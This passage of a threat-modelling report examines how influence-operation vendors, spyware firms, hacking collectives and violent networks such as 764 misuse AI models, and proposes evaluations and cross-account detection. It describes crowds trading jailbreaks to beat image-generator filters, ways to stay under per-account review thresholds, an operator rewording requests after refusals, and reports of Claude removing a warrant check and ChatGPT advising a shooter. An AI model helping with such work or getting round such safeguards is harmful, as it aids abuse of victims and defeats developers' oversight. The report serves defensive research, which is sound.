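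The saving probably differs by type of firm. Operator skill seems to matter least in bulk work, so cheap agents should help influence companies, which can discard bad comments, before they help hackers who have to get into a particular person's account. Better agents could reduce that difference.

### Political personas for several clients

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described the first detailed case of this kind. An operator ran more than 100 accounts on Twitter/X and Facebook for clients in several countries, with a separate set of political narratives for each client. Claude wrote the posts and gave each persona consistent opinions. It also made thousands of decisions that an employee would otherwise have made about whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts.

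In the Philippine case, the operators asked ChatGPT to analyse political posts, suggest themes for replies and write comments of up to about ten words. Most of the comments praised President Marcos or criticised Vice-President Duterte. The same accounts also produced ordinary marketing material.

By 2026, the operations had grown. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operation rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and its political positions seemed to depend on who was paying. BBS Bilisim's platform used census and voter data to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies in Malaysia. In Kenya, a marketer requested political posts in batches of 50 and used the same template to promote retail brands.

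OpenAI and Anthropic grade the reach of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means content stayed within one community on one platform. Category Two means it appeared on several platforms, with little sign that real people spread it further.

| Operation | Output | Measured audience |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-client operator, 2025 | More than 100 personas | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing went viral |
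| Comm&Sense, Philippines | Thousands of comments, five TikTok channels | Single-digit likes, shares or replies at best, and usually none; Category Two |
| LKM Company, France | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, more than 250 commenting accounts | Little visible engagement; Category Two |
| BBS Bilisim, Turkey | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread into real communities; Category Two |
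| Marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | Category One |

These figures suggest that the vendors were held back by having few real readers, since they could produce articles almost without limit. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because it had a radio station.

The evidence is biased towards operations with small audiences, because developers often catch these operations early and publish only the ones they catch. An operation that gets few likes may also still have influenced people. The Philippine operators, for example, wanted to flood the comment sections under news reports, which could put off other readers without persuading anyone. OpenAI judged that they had partially succeeded at best.

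Clients may keep paying for campaigns that don't work, because the vendor usually supplies the statistics. BBS Bilisim's dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account, though this doesn't show that he ordered them. Because vendors can inflate views this way, their own figures are a poor basis for estimating harm.

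France's case against BlackCore shows that a firm can stay in business even when a campaign fails to find an audience. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, detected a network of websites and social media accounts that attacked the left-wing party La France Insoumise before the municipal elections of March 2026. Technical evidence pointed to BlackCore. L'Orient Today reports that the firm is also suspected of meddling in votes in New York and Scotland. Geddes reports in *French agency links Israeli tech firm BlackCore to digital interference* that, according to Viginum's chief, investigators could not identify a sponsor.

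flyingpenguin's *Viginum Just Wrote a Sales Brochure for Blackcore Disinformation* argues that persuasion wasn't the real product. On this view, BlackCore's demonstration page offered 1,600 avatars, but what a client really buys is an operation that can survive exposure, replace its fake accounts and start again. That is one commentator's interpretation, and no client has confirmed it. It does fit other vendors' behaviour, since Comm&Sense apparently tried several times to return to ChatGPT after OpenAI banned it, and Candiru has repeatedly moved offices and changed its corporate registration.

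### The GoLaxy documents

In 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers revealed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions (Benson and Goldstein, 2026). The documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds profiles of individual users and engages them through AI personas that adapt to each person. DiMolfetta reports in *Researchers detail new 'gray zone conflict' in AI-driven Chinese propaganda* that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

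A profile is only preparation, and the figures for Americans don't show that any persona contacted them. Defense One (2025) reports that the researchers did link the company to campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. According to an essay by the Vanderbilt researchers in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy's representative denied that the company had built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals psychologically, and said no government agency had authority over it.

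The documents are strong evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell but weaker evidence of how well its system worked, because a company that wants government contracts has reason to exaggerate. Few people notice mass-produced comments, and personas that adapt to one reader would in principle address that weakness. The cases that OpenAI and Anthropic measured don't test that idea, because the vendors in those cases mostly broadcast to anyone.

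### AI in spyware and hacking for hire

Public evidence of AI use is thinner in the other two trades. Charrier and colleagues mainly forecast it for 2026, when they expect attackers to use AI to find targets and flaws faster and to develop exploits. Their 2025 count shows how strong spyware vendors had become, but does not measure how much AI contributed.

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to a surveillance vendor, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning. The results went into briefings in formal Arabic, probably for customers in the Gulf. The user had also created more than 255 synthetic accounts.

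In a leaked brochure that journalists described in 2023, S2T offered to use fake accounts to enter private chat groups and eventually compromise members' devices. Anthropic caught the 2026 project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that it had compromised any devices. If it had, a single vendor would have been using the same personas to gather information, spread messages and deliver malware.

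### Vendors that could pass a background check

Many of these companies operate legally. Israel, where NSO Group and Candiru began, licenses spyware exports. Police can also have good reasons to break into a kidnapper's phone. Vendors employ people who look for software flaws, as ordinary security companies do, so they could plausibly apply for the cyber capabilities that AI developers reserve for vetted customers.

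Checking only that an applicant is a registered company doing real security work would probably admit some spyware vendors. Asigint, an Italian subsidiary of the spyware company SIO, advertises to police and intelligence agencies. WhatsApp has taken action against Asigint for allegedly making a counterfeit version of the app, according to The Hacker News. BBS Bilisim presented its election platform as a defence against disinformation and pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

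Spyware sold to governments can still be misused. Citizen Lab found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. He was one of at least 14 people targeted with spyware in Serbia since early 2026, according to The Cyber Express' *Pegasus, New NoviSpy Variant Found on Serbian Students and Opposition Figures*. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) confirmed that the phone of Teixeira Cândido, a journalist in Angola, had been infected with Predator, spyware from the vendor Intellexa.

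The Malian platform is even harder to judge by legal status, because the client was the state. Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Checking the consultant's references might have reassured someone, because the client was a government agency.

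Excluding every company with government clients would also exclude many firms that defend hospitals and power grids. Developers need to know early what the end customer will do with the product. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, but the ban didn't affect the platform because it runs on local models inside the country.

### Persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework

Influence companies have a further advantage over hackers because OpenAI's main framework no longer covers what they do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. Persuasion is not among the tracked categories or the research categories that OpenAI is still studying for possible inclusion.

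OpenAI named three things that cover it instead: the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. The investigations have continued, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned.

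The announcement doesn't specify which of the five criteria for tracked risks persuasion failed to meet. It most likely fell short because its harm is hard to measure and seldom instantaneous. A threshold that nobody could measure would add little to a framework meant for catastrophes. The small audiences in the table also support OpenAI's decision, because the harm from a comment with three likes is far below the scale of thousands of deaths.

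The drawback of this decision is that usage rules and investigations deal with accounts after someone has started to misuse them. The framework does not commit OpenAI to estimating, before a release, whether a new model would let an influence company serve five times as many clients, or to strengthening its safeguards if so.

Anthropic tests in advance whether its models would assist influence operations, using simulated conversations that follow the step-by-step tactics of a real operation. In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, it reported that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. These tests are useful, but they measure how often a model refuses, not how much a vendor gains when it doesn't. When Claude refused parts of the Malaysian project, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building.

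### Cost per client, and who the client is

A vendor needs reliable output in large volumes more than it needs a single excellent answer. In its prompts, LKM Company required a fixed data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, so that software could publish the articles without anyone reading them. If the model had broken the format in one article out of ten, the company would have had to hire people to check them.

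Vendors also have to keep repairing what they have sold, because phone makers patch flaws and social networks delete accounts. The Russian operator that Anthropic caught with DarkSword had agents that noticed when security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it evaded them. With the same ability, a spyware vendor could support many more customers without hiring more engineers.

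A firm with many clients also needs its model to keep their work separate. A persona that praises one client's candidate and later praises a rival for another client exposes both campaigns. Threat models for these firms should therefore give more attention to long-term memory and consistent personas than single-conversation tests do.

An assessment could measure this as cost per client served. Evaluators would ask a small professional team to run campaigns for fictional clients on a closed imitation of a social network, first with ordinary software and then with the model. They would add clients until quality fell below an agreed standard, and count staff hours, computing costs and the work of replacing banned accounts. In the invented example, if bans added $15,000 of work per client, the cost would rise from $30,000 to $45,000. That increase would directly measure the safeguards' effect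 on a vendor, and it could show progress even if no ban put the company out of business.

To test whether developers scrutinize end customers, an auditor could set up a real small security company with a fictional client that no responsible developer would want to help, and have the company apply for vetted access. The auditor would record whether the developer asked who the clients were, checked the answer, and noticed when a new client arrived six months later. A vendor whose main selling point is secrecy will resist such questions, and some clients buy through a broker who conceals their identity even from the vendor. Developers could at least require vetted companies to record the client for each project and let an auditor inspect the records.

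## Loose online collectives

Some groups that misuse AI models have no list of members. People join for an evening or a year, copy what others post and leave. These groups have nobody who can answer an auditor's questions, unlike a security company that applies for vetted access, which also has a name and an address.

Members of a loose online collective share tools, imitate one another and gain status by achieving things the others admire. The group has no fixed membership, chain of command or shared plan. A threat model can't describe it with a single skill level and a single aim, because a member can do whatever another member has just explained in the chat.

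| Group | Who chooses the targets | What passes between participants | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang | Leaders, or members who agree on a plan | Instructions and money | Arresting the core members |
| Botnet (hijacked devices under one operator's control) | The operator | Commands | Cutting the devices off from the operator |
| Unconnected users | Each person alone | Nothing | Stopping each person separately |
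| Loose collective | Each person, often by copying others | Tools, tips and praise | Making the shared tools and tips useless |

An assessor can distinguish a loose collective from similar actor types by asking what would happen if the participants could no longer communicate. Unconnected users would carry on as before, and a botnet would soon be useless to its operator. Members of a collective could keep using what they had already learned, but would fall behind as developers fixed known weaknesses. An incident can involve more than one type, because gangs often form inside a collective and recruit from it.

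### The celebrity images of January 2024

In an early case that came close to the pure type, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X in January 2024. One stayed up for 17 hours and had more than 45 million views, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024). Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the images to a community on the message board 4chan, from which they had moved to the messaging app Telegram and then to X.

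For weeks, 4chan users held daily competitions to get past the filters on popular image generators, including Microsoft's Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E (Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, 2024). CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* calls this a "game". Nobody had to assign work or pay anyone. Users shared tips that others could try the same day.

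*Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (The New York Times, 2024) describes Graphika's conclusion about the images' origin as only probable. But the news site 404 Media also found people trading the images on 4chan and in a private Telegram channel, and identified Microsoft Designer as the tool, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Microsoft then added protections. Graphika thought the community would see new restrictions as another obstacle to beat. If so, a stronger filter makes success rarer but also more impressive. An assessor who assumes that people give up when misuse gets harder would miss this effect.

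### Five thousand attempts at one safeguard

Suppose that 5,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, and that one person's result has no bearing on another's. Each of them fails with probability 0.999, so:

Chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

On average, five of the 5,000 people succeed, and only those five have usable access to the model if they keep the method to themselves. If one of them posts it and it works for everyone, all 5,000 have usable access. In the four-factor notation, A for this group rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, although nobody has become more skilled and the model hasn't changed.

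The 99.3% figure holds only if the attempts are independent, but members of a collective copy one another. If 100 people try the same method, they may all fail for the same reason. Everyone in the group may also fail because the safeguard has no weakness that any of them could find. The table keeps each person's average chance at 1 in 1,000 and changes only how correlated the failures are.

| How the attempts are related | Chance that at least one works | Average number with access, without sharing | Average number with access, with sharing |
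|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 are independent | 99.3% | 5 | 4,966 |
| The group has only 50 methods, and 100 people try each | 4.9% | 5 | 244 |
| 90% chance that nobody can succeed, 10% chance that each person has a 1 in 100 chance | 10% | 5 | 500 |

Correlated failures can therefore make success unlikely when it would otherwise be almost certain. They weaken the argument about numbers much more than the argument about sharing, since even with only 50 methods, sharing multiplies the average number of people with access by almost 50. The developer also faces the risk again with each release. If every new model had an independent 10% chance of a weakness that the group could find, the chance of at least one over seven releases would be 52%.

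Research on communities that trade jailbreaks gives some idea of which row is closest to reality. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified 131 such communities on platforms including Reddit and Discord. *PrompTrend* (2025) tested methods collected online and found that those from Discord worked 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. At 2.8%, about 105 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. But the 2.8% could also be an average of a few methods that often work and many that never do, and repeating those that never work would not help.

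There is some evidence that members' ideas overlap. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Harmful answers had become less common over time, while users' strategies had stayed much the same. If all members can only reach the same level of complexity, the thousandth member adds much less than the tenth. But attempts of similar complexity could still differ from one another.

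The same paper warns that academic researchers may be the only source of truly new and complex jailbreaks, and that a breakthrough could spread quickly. A collective would then only have to copy the jailbreak. Both 2025 papers predate the safeguards of late 2026, so their figures are a poor guide to current success rates.

### Who did what in Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters

Collectives can also combine different skills. For example, an attack might have four steps, each needing a skill that one person in ten has. If the skills are unrelated, only one person in 10,000 has all four, so a collective of 5,000 probably contains nobody who could do the whole attack alone. But a random 50 of its members would have a 98% chance of including at least one person with each skill. Those people would still have to find one another, trust one another and agree on a target, and in doing so they would start to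 become a gang.

The best-documented example is The Com (short for The Community), a mostly English-speaking set of overlapping online networks. The FBI (2025) estimates that it has thousands of current or recent members, typically aged 11 to 25, and says they add people to their groups and splinter when a goal requires it. Some of these networks are organised around violence and coercion. In a separate warning, the FBI says that members of the hacking scene gain status from their skills and the size of their accounts, and show off stolen cryptocurrency to one another.

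In August 2025, a Telegram channel appeared called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a name that combines those of three hacking groups, Scattered Spider, LAPSUS$ and ShinyHunters. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported the common view that the three had merged. *Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters*, by the security company LevelBlue, instead describes a brand that several actors share. LevelBlue counted about 30 active handles, but writing style and posting times suggested that fewer than five people ran the core operation.

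By the definition above, that core is a gang and The Com is the collective around it. The gang made heavy use of its followers, who could contribute to extortion without being able to hack. It posted polls on its channel inviting them to join harassment campaigns, sometimes for money, and offered rewards to employees who would give it access to their companies' networks.

*ShinyHunters Calling* (Büyükkaya, 2025), written for the security company EclecticIQ, describes how ShinyHunters divided its work. A leader who goes by ShinyCorp recruited people and sold stolen data. One member, Rey, directed break-ins through internet-facing equipment, while another, Sevy, focused on phone calls that tricked employees into granting access. ShinyHunters also hired callers from Scattered Spider, although Büyükkaya found no direct relationship between the two groups.

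Büyükkaya reports that people linked to ShinyHunters used commercial AI voice services to automate calls, with a language model that adapted to the victim's reactions. LevelBlue also saw a member share a screenshot of automated calling tools. But ShinyCorp was still choosing recruits for their proven skill on the phone, which suggests that AI callers had supplemented human callers rather than replaced them. In September 2026, Google's chief threat analyst said it was safe to assume that every threat actor uses AI in some capacity (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). That assumption is a sensible default for a threat model, but it is weak evidence of how much any one group gains from AI.

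Rey, who was 15 at the time, told KrebsOnSecurity that the group's ransomware was a version of software from an earlier gang, Hellcat, that he had modified with AI tools. He also said he had more or less given Hellcat's source code away. This is his own account, but it describes a plausible route for AI uplift in a collective, in which one person writes a program, many people get it, and a coding model helps each of them adapt it without the original author's help.

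Even ShinyHunters' aims would be hard to capture in an actor profile. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, a study of six years of the group's activity by Sekoia, another security company, found that each year's targets depended on which way in was cheapest to use at scale. The group usually wants money, but *ShinyHunters trades financial extortion for a reckless war of ego* (Kapko, 2026) reported that in September 2026 it claimed to have stolen data on almost every FBI agent and demanded that the bureau withdraw or amend an advisory about it. The FBI had not confirmed the amount of data or attributed the breach to the group. The group complained, among other things, that the advisory linked it to The Com, a link in which Sekoia has high confidence.

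### Do collectives last long enough to do severe harm?

A sceptic would say that the worst attacks take months of patient, secret work, which loose collectives are bad at. Much evidence supports this. The FBI describes members of the hacking scene who steal one another's cryptocurrency after a boast or an insult. Rey made enough mistakes that KrebsOnSecurity identified him and contacted his father. It seems unlikely that such people could run a hidden biological laboratory together for a year.

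Loose online collectives have done serious damage. A senior member of Scattered Spider pleaded guilty in April 2026 over breaches of at least a dozen major technology companies and the theft of tens of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, KrebsOnSecurity reported. US authorities have linked two members of the group to $115 million in ransoms (Krebs, *Feds Tie ‘Scattered Spider’ Duo to $115M in Ransoms*). In May 2026, the FBI warned about an attack, claimed by ShinyHunters, that interrupted a learning platform used by schools and universities across the United States (*ShinyHunters*, 2026). Cluley (2026), in *FBI warns students and staff that ShinyHunters may come knocking*, identified the platform as Canvas.

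A group's name can also survive its members' arrests. Telegram removed the Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters channels at least 16 times, and their operators rebuilt them each time. Sekoia attributes ShinyHunters' survival to the several separate clusters of people who now use the name. After arrests in autumn 2026, the group's leak site went offline, and imposters began offering old stolen data as new. A site that the security company Cyble considers genuine appeared on 23 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026). The previous site had listed 161 entries in about a year, but that number is a poor measure of damage. Sekoia found that the group's claims have repeatedly exceeded what victims later confirmed.

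These cases only partly answer the sceptic. They are good evidence that a collective can produce dangerous gangs, but not that thousands of casual members could carry out a catastrophic attack. Small cores of skilled people seem to have done most of the damage, with a collective supplying recruits, tools and an audience. Even $115 million is far below the $1 billion minimum that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets for a single incident.

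A loose online collective may not need to last long to cause harm. If members find a way around a safeguard and post it, a more patient attacker can use it after they have lost interest. AI agents are also shortening some of the work. ITPro reported that Google described attackers who used agents to break into a cloud resource, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. Even a group that quarrels often can probably cooperate for that long.

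### Testing against pooled attempts

For a collective, a model's average refusal rate matters less than whether any member can find a way around refusals that others can reliably repeat. The model's skill at adapting someone else's program also matters more than usual, because it lets members use what others have built.

Developers already hire specialists to attack their safeguards, but a small team may be more skilled and less varied than a crowd. Its results also reveal little about very small probabilities. If 500 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, at least one person in a crowd of 5,000 would almost certainly succeed. To show with the same confidence that a crowd of that size has less than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 300,000 independent failures. No company could hire enough people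 for that, so software would have to make most of the attempts, with people supplying the unusual ideas.

Evaluators still need to measure how much sharing helps a collective. They could recruit several hundred people with varied backgrounds, have half work alone, and give the other half a shared chat with a leaderboard. They would record how many different methods each half tried, how soon someone succeeded, and how many others could repeat the success. Public bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, are similar but give people a reason to keep their ideas secret until they have claimed the prize. Test participants should earn more when their tips work for others, because members of a real collective gain status that way.

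Testing should continue after the first successful attack until the developer has fixed the weakness. If 5,000 people use a method for two days, they have 10,000 person-days of access, while one secretive person who uses it for two months has about 60. But a method that 5,000 people know is also much easier for a developer to discover, and one fix can end access for all of them.

### Detecting misuse across accounts

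Many misuse detectors judge one account at a time, which works for catching a persistent individual but can miss a collective. If a rule sends an account to a reviewer after five suspicious requests, 5,000 people can send three each, or 15,000 in total, without triggering a review. Bans have a similar weakness, because the other members keep their accounts and whatever the banned person taught them.

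Anthropic found the companies copying Claude by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods. Members of a collective pay separately and live in different places, so a developer would have to look for similar requests instead. If hundreds of unrelated accounts suddenly began sending suspicious requests with the same unusual wording, that would suggest somebody had posted a new method. The developer could then fix the weakness without first deciding which of those users were dangerous.

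A detector that flags requests only for similar wording would produce many false alarms, because thousands of people copy harmless prompts from popular videos or school assignments. Comparing only requests that already look suspicious would reduce errors and the amount of private conversation the system examines. Developers should also test how small a group the detector can identify, for example by planting the same harmless phrase in requests from 10, 100 and 1,000 accounts.

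A single developer sees only part of a collective's activity. The 4chan users tried image generators from more than one company, so a method that one developer had fixed might have worked on another's product. Developers could warn one another about new methods without exchanging users' identities. They could also watch the places where methods first appear. *PrompTrend* found 43% of its jailbreaks on Discord first, and warned that defenders who monitor only formal collections see jailbreaks after a community has refined them. Neither measure would detect members who run an open-weight model on their own computers, though developers could still learn from what those members post.

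## Nihilistic violent networks and minors

Hackers in The Com, the set of overlapping networks that produced Scattered Spider, gain status mainly through technical skill, but people in other parts of The Com gain it through cruelty. The best-known network of this kind is 764, whose members pressure children into hurting themselves on camera. Many of the offenders are also under 18, so they may have plenty of time but little money or expertise.

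In 2025, US prosecutors introduced a category for such cases, "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE). The FBI's definition covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that stem mainly from "hatred of society at large" and a wish to collapse it through chaos and destruction (quoted in Andrews, 2026). The FBI puts the 764 network in this category, along with some neo-Nazi groups and an online subculture fascinated by mass killers.

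### Coercion and status in 764

A 15-year-old in Texas started 764 in 2021, according to ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026). He later received an 80-year prison sentence. After several early members were arrested, the network split into many offshoots. An FBI agent said on the bureau's podcast that the original network no longer exists and people now use its name as shorthand for this kind of abuse.

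The FBI warned the public in March 2025 that offenders meet children on ordinary social media, games and messaging apps. They pose as a friend or romantic partner, then use threats and blackmail to demand increasingly harmful acts. They often look for children already struggling with depression or an eating disorder. Most victims are between 10 and 17, though the FBI has seen some as young as nine.

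Offenders use recordings of the abuse to control the victim and to impress other members. Argentino's *Beyond the Headlines* draws on more than three years of observing The Com and describes "clout" as its currency. Groups admit newcomers who have recorded a crime, and members then compete to outdo one another.

Argentino also collected public reports of 194 arrests linked to The Com in 29 countries between 2020 and 2025. The average age was 20.4 for those arrested and 15.3 for victims. The youngest person arrested was 11, and the youngest victim was eight. The average for those arrested probably overstates the age of offenders, because courts often seal cases against minors. Some of the arrests were purely for cybercrime, so the figures don't describe 764 alone.

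Some offenders were victims first. Argentino describes people who enter these groups after abuse or other trauma and come to see harming others as a way to survive. An actor profile that separates attackers from victims will misdescribe a 14-year-old who is being blackmailed and has started blackmailing others.

Authorities have begun to treat minors as offenders in their own right. In September 2026, the FBI announced the first federal case in which a court had found a minor responsible for crimes connected to 764 (Kapko, 2026, *Jail time for Maine child in 764 marks turning point*). The 17-year-old received a term of detention. In Canada, the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity, a youth in Alberta is under a court order because investigators feared offences related to the network, according to the federal police (RCMP, 2026).

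### What the official figures count

The FBI's published figures rise steadily but don't all measure the same thing. The earliest figure in the table comes from ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). Two others come from *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, and from The Washington Times (2026).

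| Date | FBI figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 250 | Investigations into 764 | ABC News |
| December 2025 | More than 350 | Investigations into 764 and other NVE groups | NCITE |
| February 2026 | More than 350 | Individuals tied to 764 and its offshoots | The Washington Times |
| August 2026 | More than 450 | Open cases tied to NVE | ABC News |
| September 2026 | More than 500 | People allegedly involved in 764 and its offshoots | Kapko |

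One investigation can involve several people, and NVE includes groups other than 764. The table is therefore good evidence that the FBI's workload has grown, but weak evidence of how fast the abuse is growing. Some of the increase may come from better reporting and from police who now know what to look for.

The arrest figures are harder to interpret. The Daily Wire's *FBI Sees Dramatic Increase In Arrests Of 'Nihilistic Violent Extremism'* reported that NVE arrests rose 490% in the 2025 fiscal year and that most were associated with 764. But prosecutors only introduced the label partway through that year, so the FBI must have compared the total with very few arrests, or with arrests it had originally recorded under other names. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in 'nihilistic violent extremism' arrests this year* reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, put the rise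 in arrests related to 764 at 20%. The two figures are too different to both measure the growth of the same problem.

### What a cause tells an analyst

Analysts usually start a profile of an ideological terrorist with the person's cause. From it, they infer whom the attacker regards as an enemy, which acts would embarrass the movement, and how long its members might prepare. Some of these inferences fail when the attacker has no cause.

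Predictions about targets fail most clearly, because members of 764 choose children they can reach and frighten, and the victims don't represent anything. Physical attacks are somewhat more predictable. NCITE (2025) notes that schools and churches attract extremists because they are accessible and their security is easier to get around. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) has linked networks connected to 764 to at least four school shootings and five foiled plots, according to The Signal's *FBI sounds new alarm on nihilistic violent extremist groups targeting children* (2026). An assessor can therefore expect attacks on poorly protected places, but can't work out which ones from a list of enemies.

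A movement that wants supporters has a reason to avoid acts that would disgust them, but in 764 such acts can raise a member's standing. One neo-Nazi group publicly broke with 764 in 2024, partly over the network's sexual abuse of children. Members of 764 still seem to respond to the risk of prison. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security company Unit 221B, told Kapko that the lack of federal charges against minors had encouraged them to do as much harm as possible before turning 18, and then to recruit younger children to do it for them.

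People without a cause can still plan. In October 2026, a 21-year-old who had led 764 for nearly four years pleaded guilty to conspiring to exploit minors sexually, according to ABC News' *Leader of extremist '764' network pleads guilty to sexually exploiting children* (2026). Prosecutors said the group had formal rules for joining. Winning a child's trust can also take a long time. Many of these offenders have the patience for a complicated attack, though they may lack the money and technical skill.

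The loss of restraint matters most for weapons that nobody can aim. Someone who wants to found a new state has a reason not to start an epidemic, because it could kill their own supporters, but someone who wants only destruction lacks that reason. Argentino lists bioterrorism among the crimes associated with the part of The Com that acts offline, but gives no example. In the four-factor notation, these networks might therefore add a few people to N for biological weapons. Their chance of success, S, would probably be very low until an AI system can do much more of the work.

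### What is known about their use of AI

Public evidence that these networks use AI is thin. In *Statement of Kash Patel*, his May 2026 testimony to the Senate, Patel (2026) named "AI-generated content" alongside sadistic online exploitation as a threat to children, but gave no figure for how many offenders use it. As early as 2023, the FBI's *Violent Online Groups Extort Minors to Self-Harm* warned that advances in content creation were giving offenders new ways to find and target minors.

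Blackmail of this kind often begins with an image the child has sent, so a child who never sent one was harder to coerce. Synthetic images could weaken that protection, because an offender who can fabricate a convincing image doesn't need the child to send one. The technology also lets pupils make fake nude images of classmates, usually with no connection to a violent network, so a rise in synthetic abuse images can't be attributed to 764 without further evidence.

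AI could also help an offender impersonate someone a child would trust. Criminals elsewhere in The Com already use AI voices to deceive companies' employees, and GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that people who belong to both those groups and the violent networks could pass such tactics on. This is plausible, but no official figure shows how often offenders have used AI impersonation to coerce children.

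The best evidence of AI use concerns propaganda. Lucini (2026), in *An 'Ode to Violence'*, found that far-right extremists, jihadists and members of the subculture devoted to mass killers regularly used Viggle, an AI video tool, to spread propaganda. More generally, Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, found that terrorists had been relatively slow to adopt generative AI and mostly used it to improve what they already did. But the tools have become much more capable since Wells wrote in September 2025, and teenagers may adopt new software faster than established terrorist groups do.

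### Violent cases with recorded chatbot use

Investigators and journalists have found chatbot records in several violent cases. None of the three in the table has a proven link to 764.

| Case | Reported chatbot use | Connection to a network |
|---|---|---|
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | The bomber researched explosives with an AI chat application | Prosecutors described one accomplice and no network |
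| Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, February 2026 | The shooter discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months | Interest in violent videos and earlier shooters, but no established membership |
| Massachusetts, reported August 2026 | A 17-year-old used ChatGPT to plan the murder of family members | None reported |

The Palm Springs attack destroyed a fertility clinic and killed the bomber. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes his belief that people should not be born without their consent and that it is better not to exist. The attack fits the ordinary ideological profile because this belief, though it may sound nihilistic, led directly to the choice of target.

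It is unclear how much the chatbot helped the Palm Springs bomber. The records date from January, almost four months before the attack. Prosecutors alleged that another man then supplied large quantities of material and stayed with the bomber for two weeks while they ran experiments. The government's announcement provides none of what an estimate of uplift would need: the chatbot's answers, some idea of what the bomber could have found with a search engine, and a way to separate the chatbot's contribution from the other man's.

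In Tumbler Ridge, an 18-year-old killed eight people, five of them pupils at the local secondary school. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones, which said it had seen months of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT about violence. The magazine did not disclose its sources, according to *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026). If the account is accurate, ChatGPT gave the shooter practical advice as well as company. But nobody can tell from the conversations alone whether the attack would have happened without them.

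There were other influences too. An ISD analyst told The Tyee (2026) that the shooter had written about severe mental illness, suicidal thoughts, isolation and an "addiction" to violent videos. The ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism, found that the shooter was interested in earlier mass shooters but found no manifesto. Argentino counts the video forum as part of the same wider subculture as The Com, but using such a forum is much weaker evidence than membership of 764 would be.

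The Massachusetts case rests on a short report from a partisan news site, *17-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Plot Family Massacre in Massachusetts* (Charles, 2026). A minor reportedly used a general-purpose chatbot in the plot, but the report offers little evidence of what the chatbot added.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account the year before the attack and considered alerting the Canadian authorities, but contacted the RCMP only after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, posted by MCAC, a Maryland state security centre. So detection worked to some extent, and any failure came in deciding what to do next.

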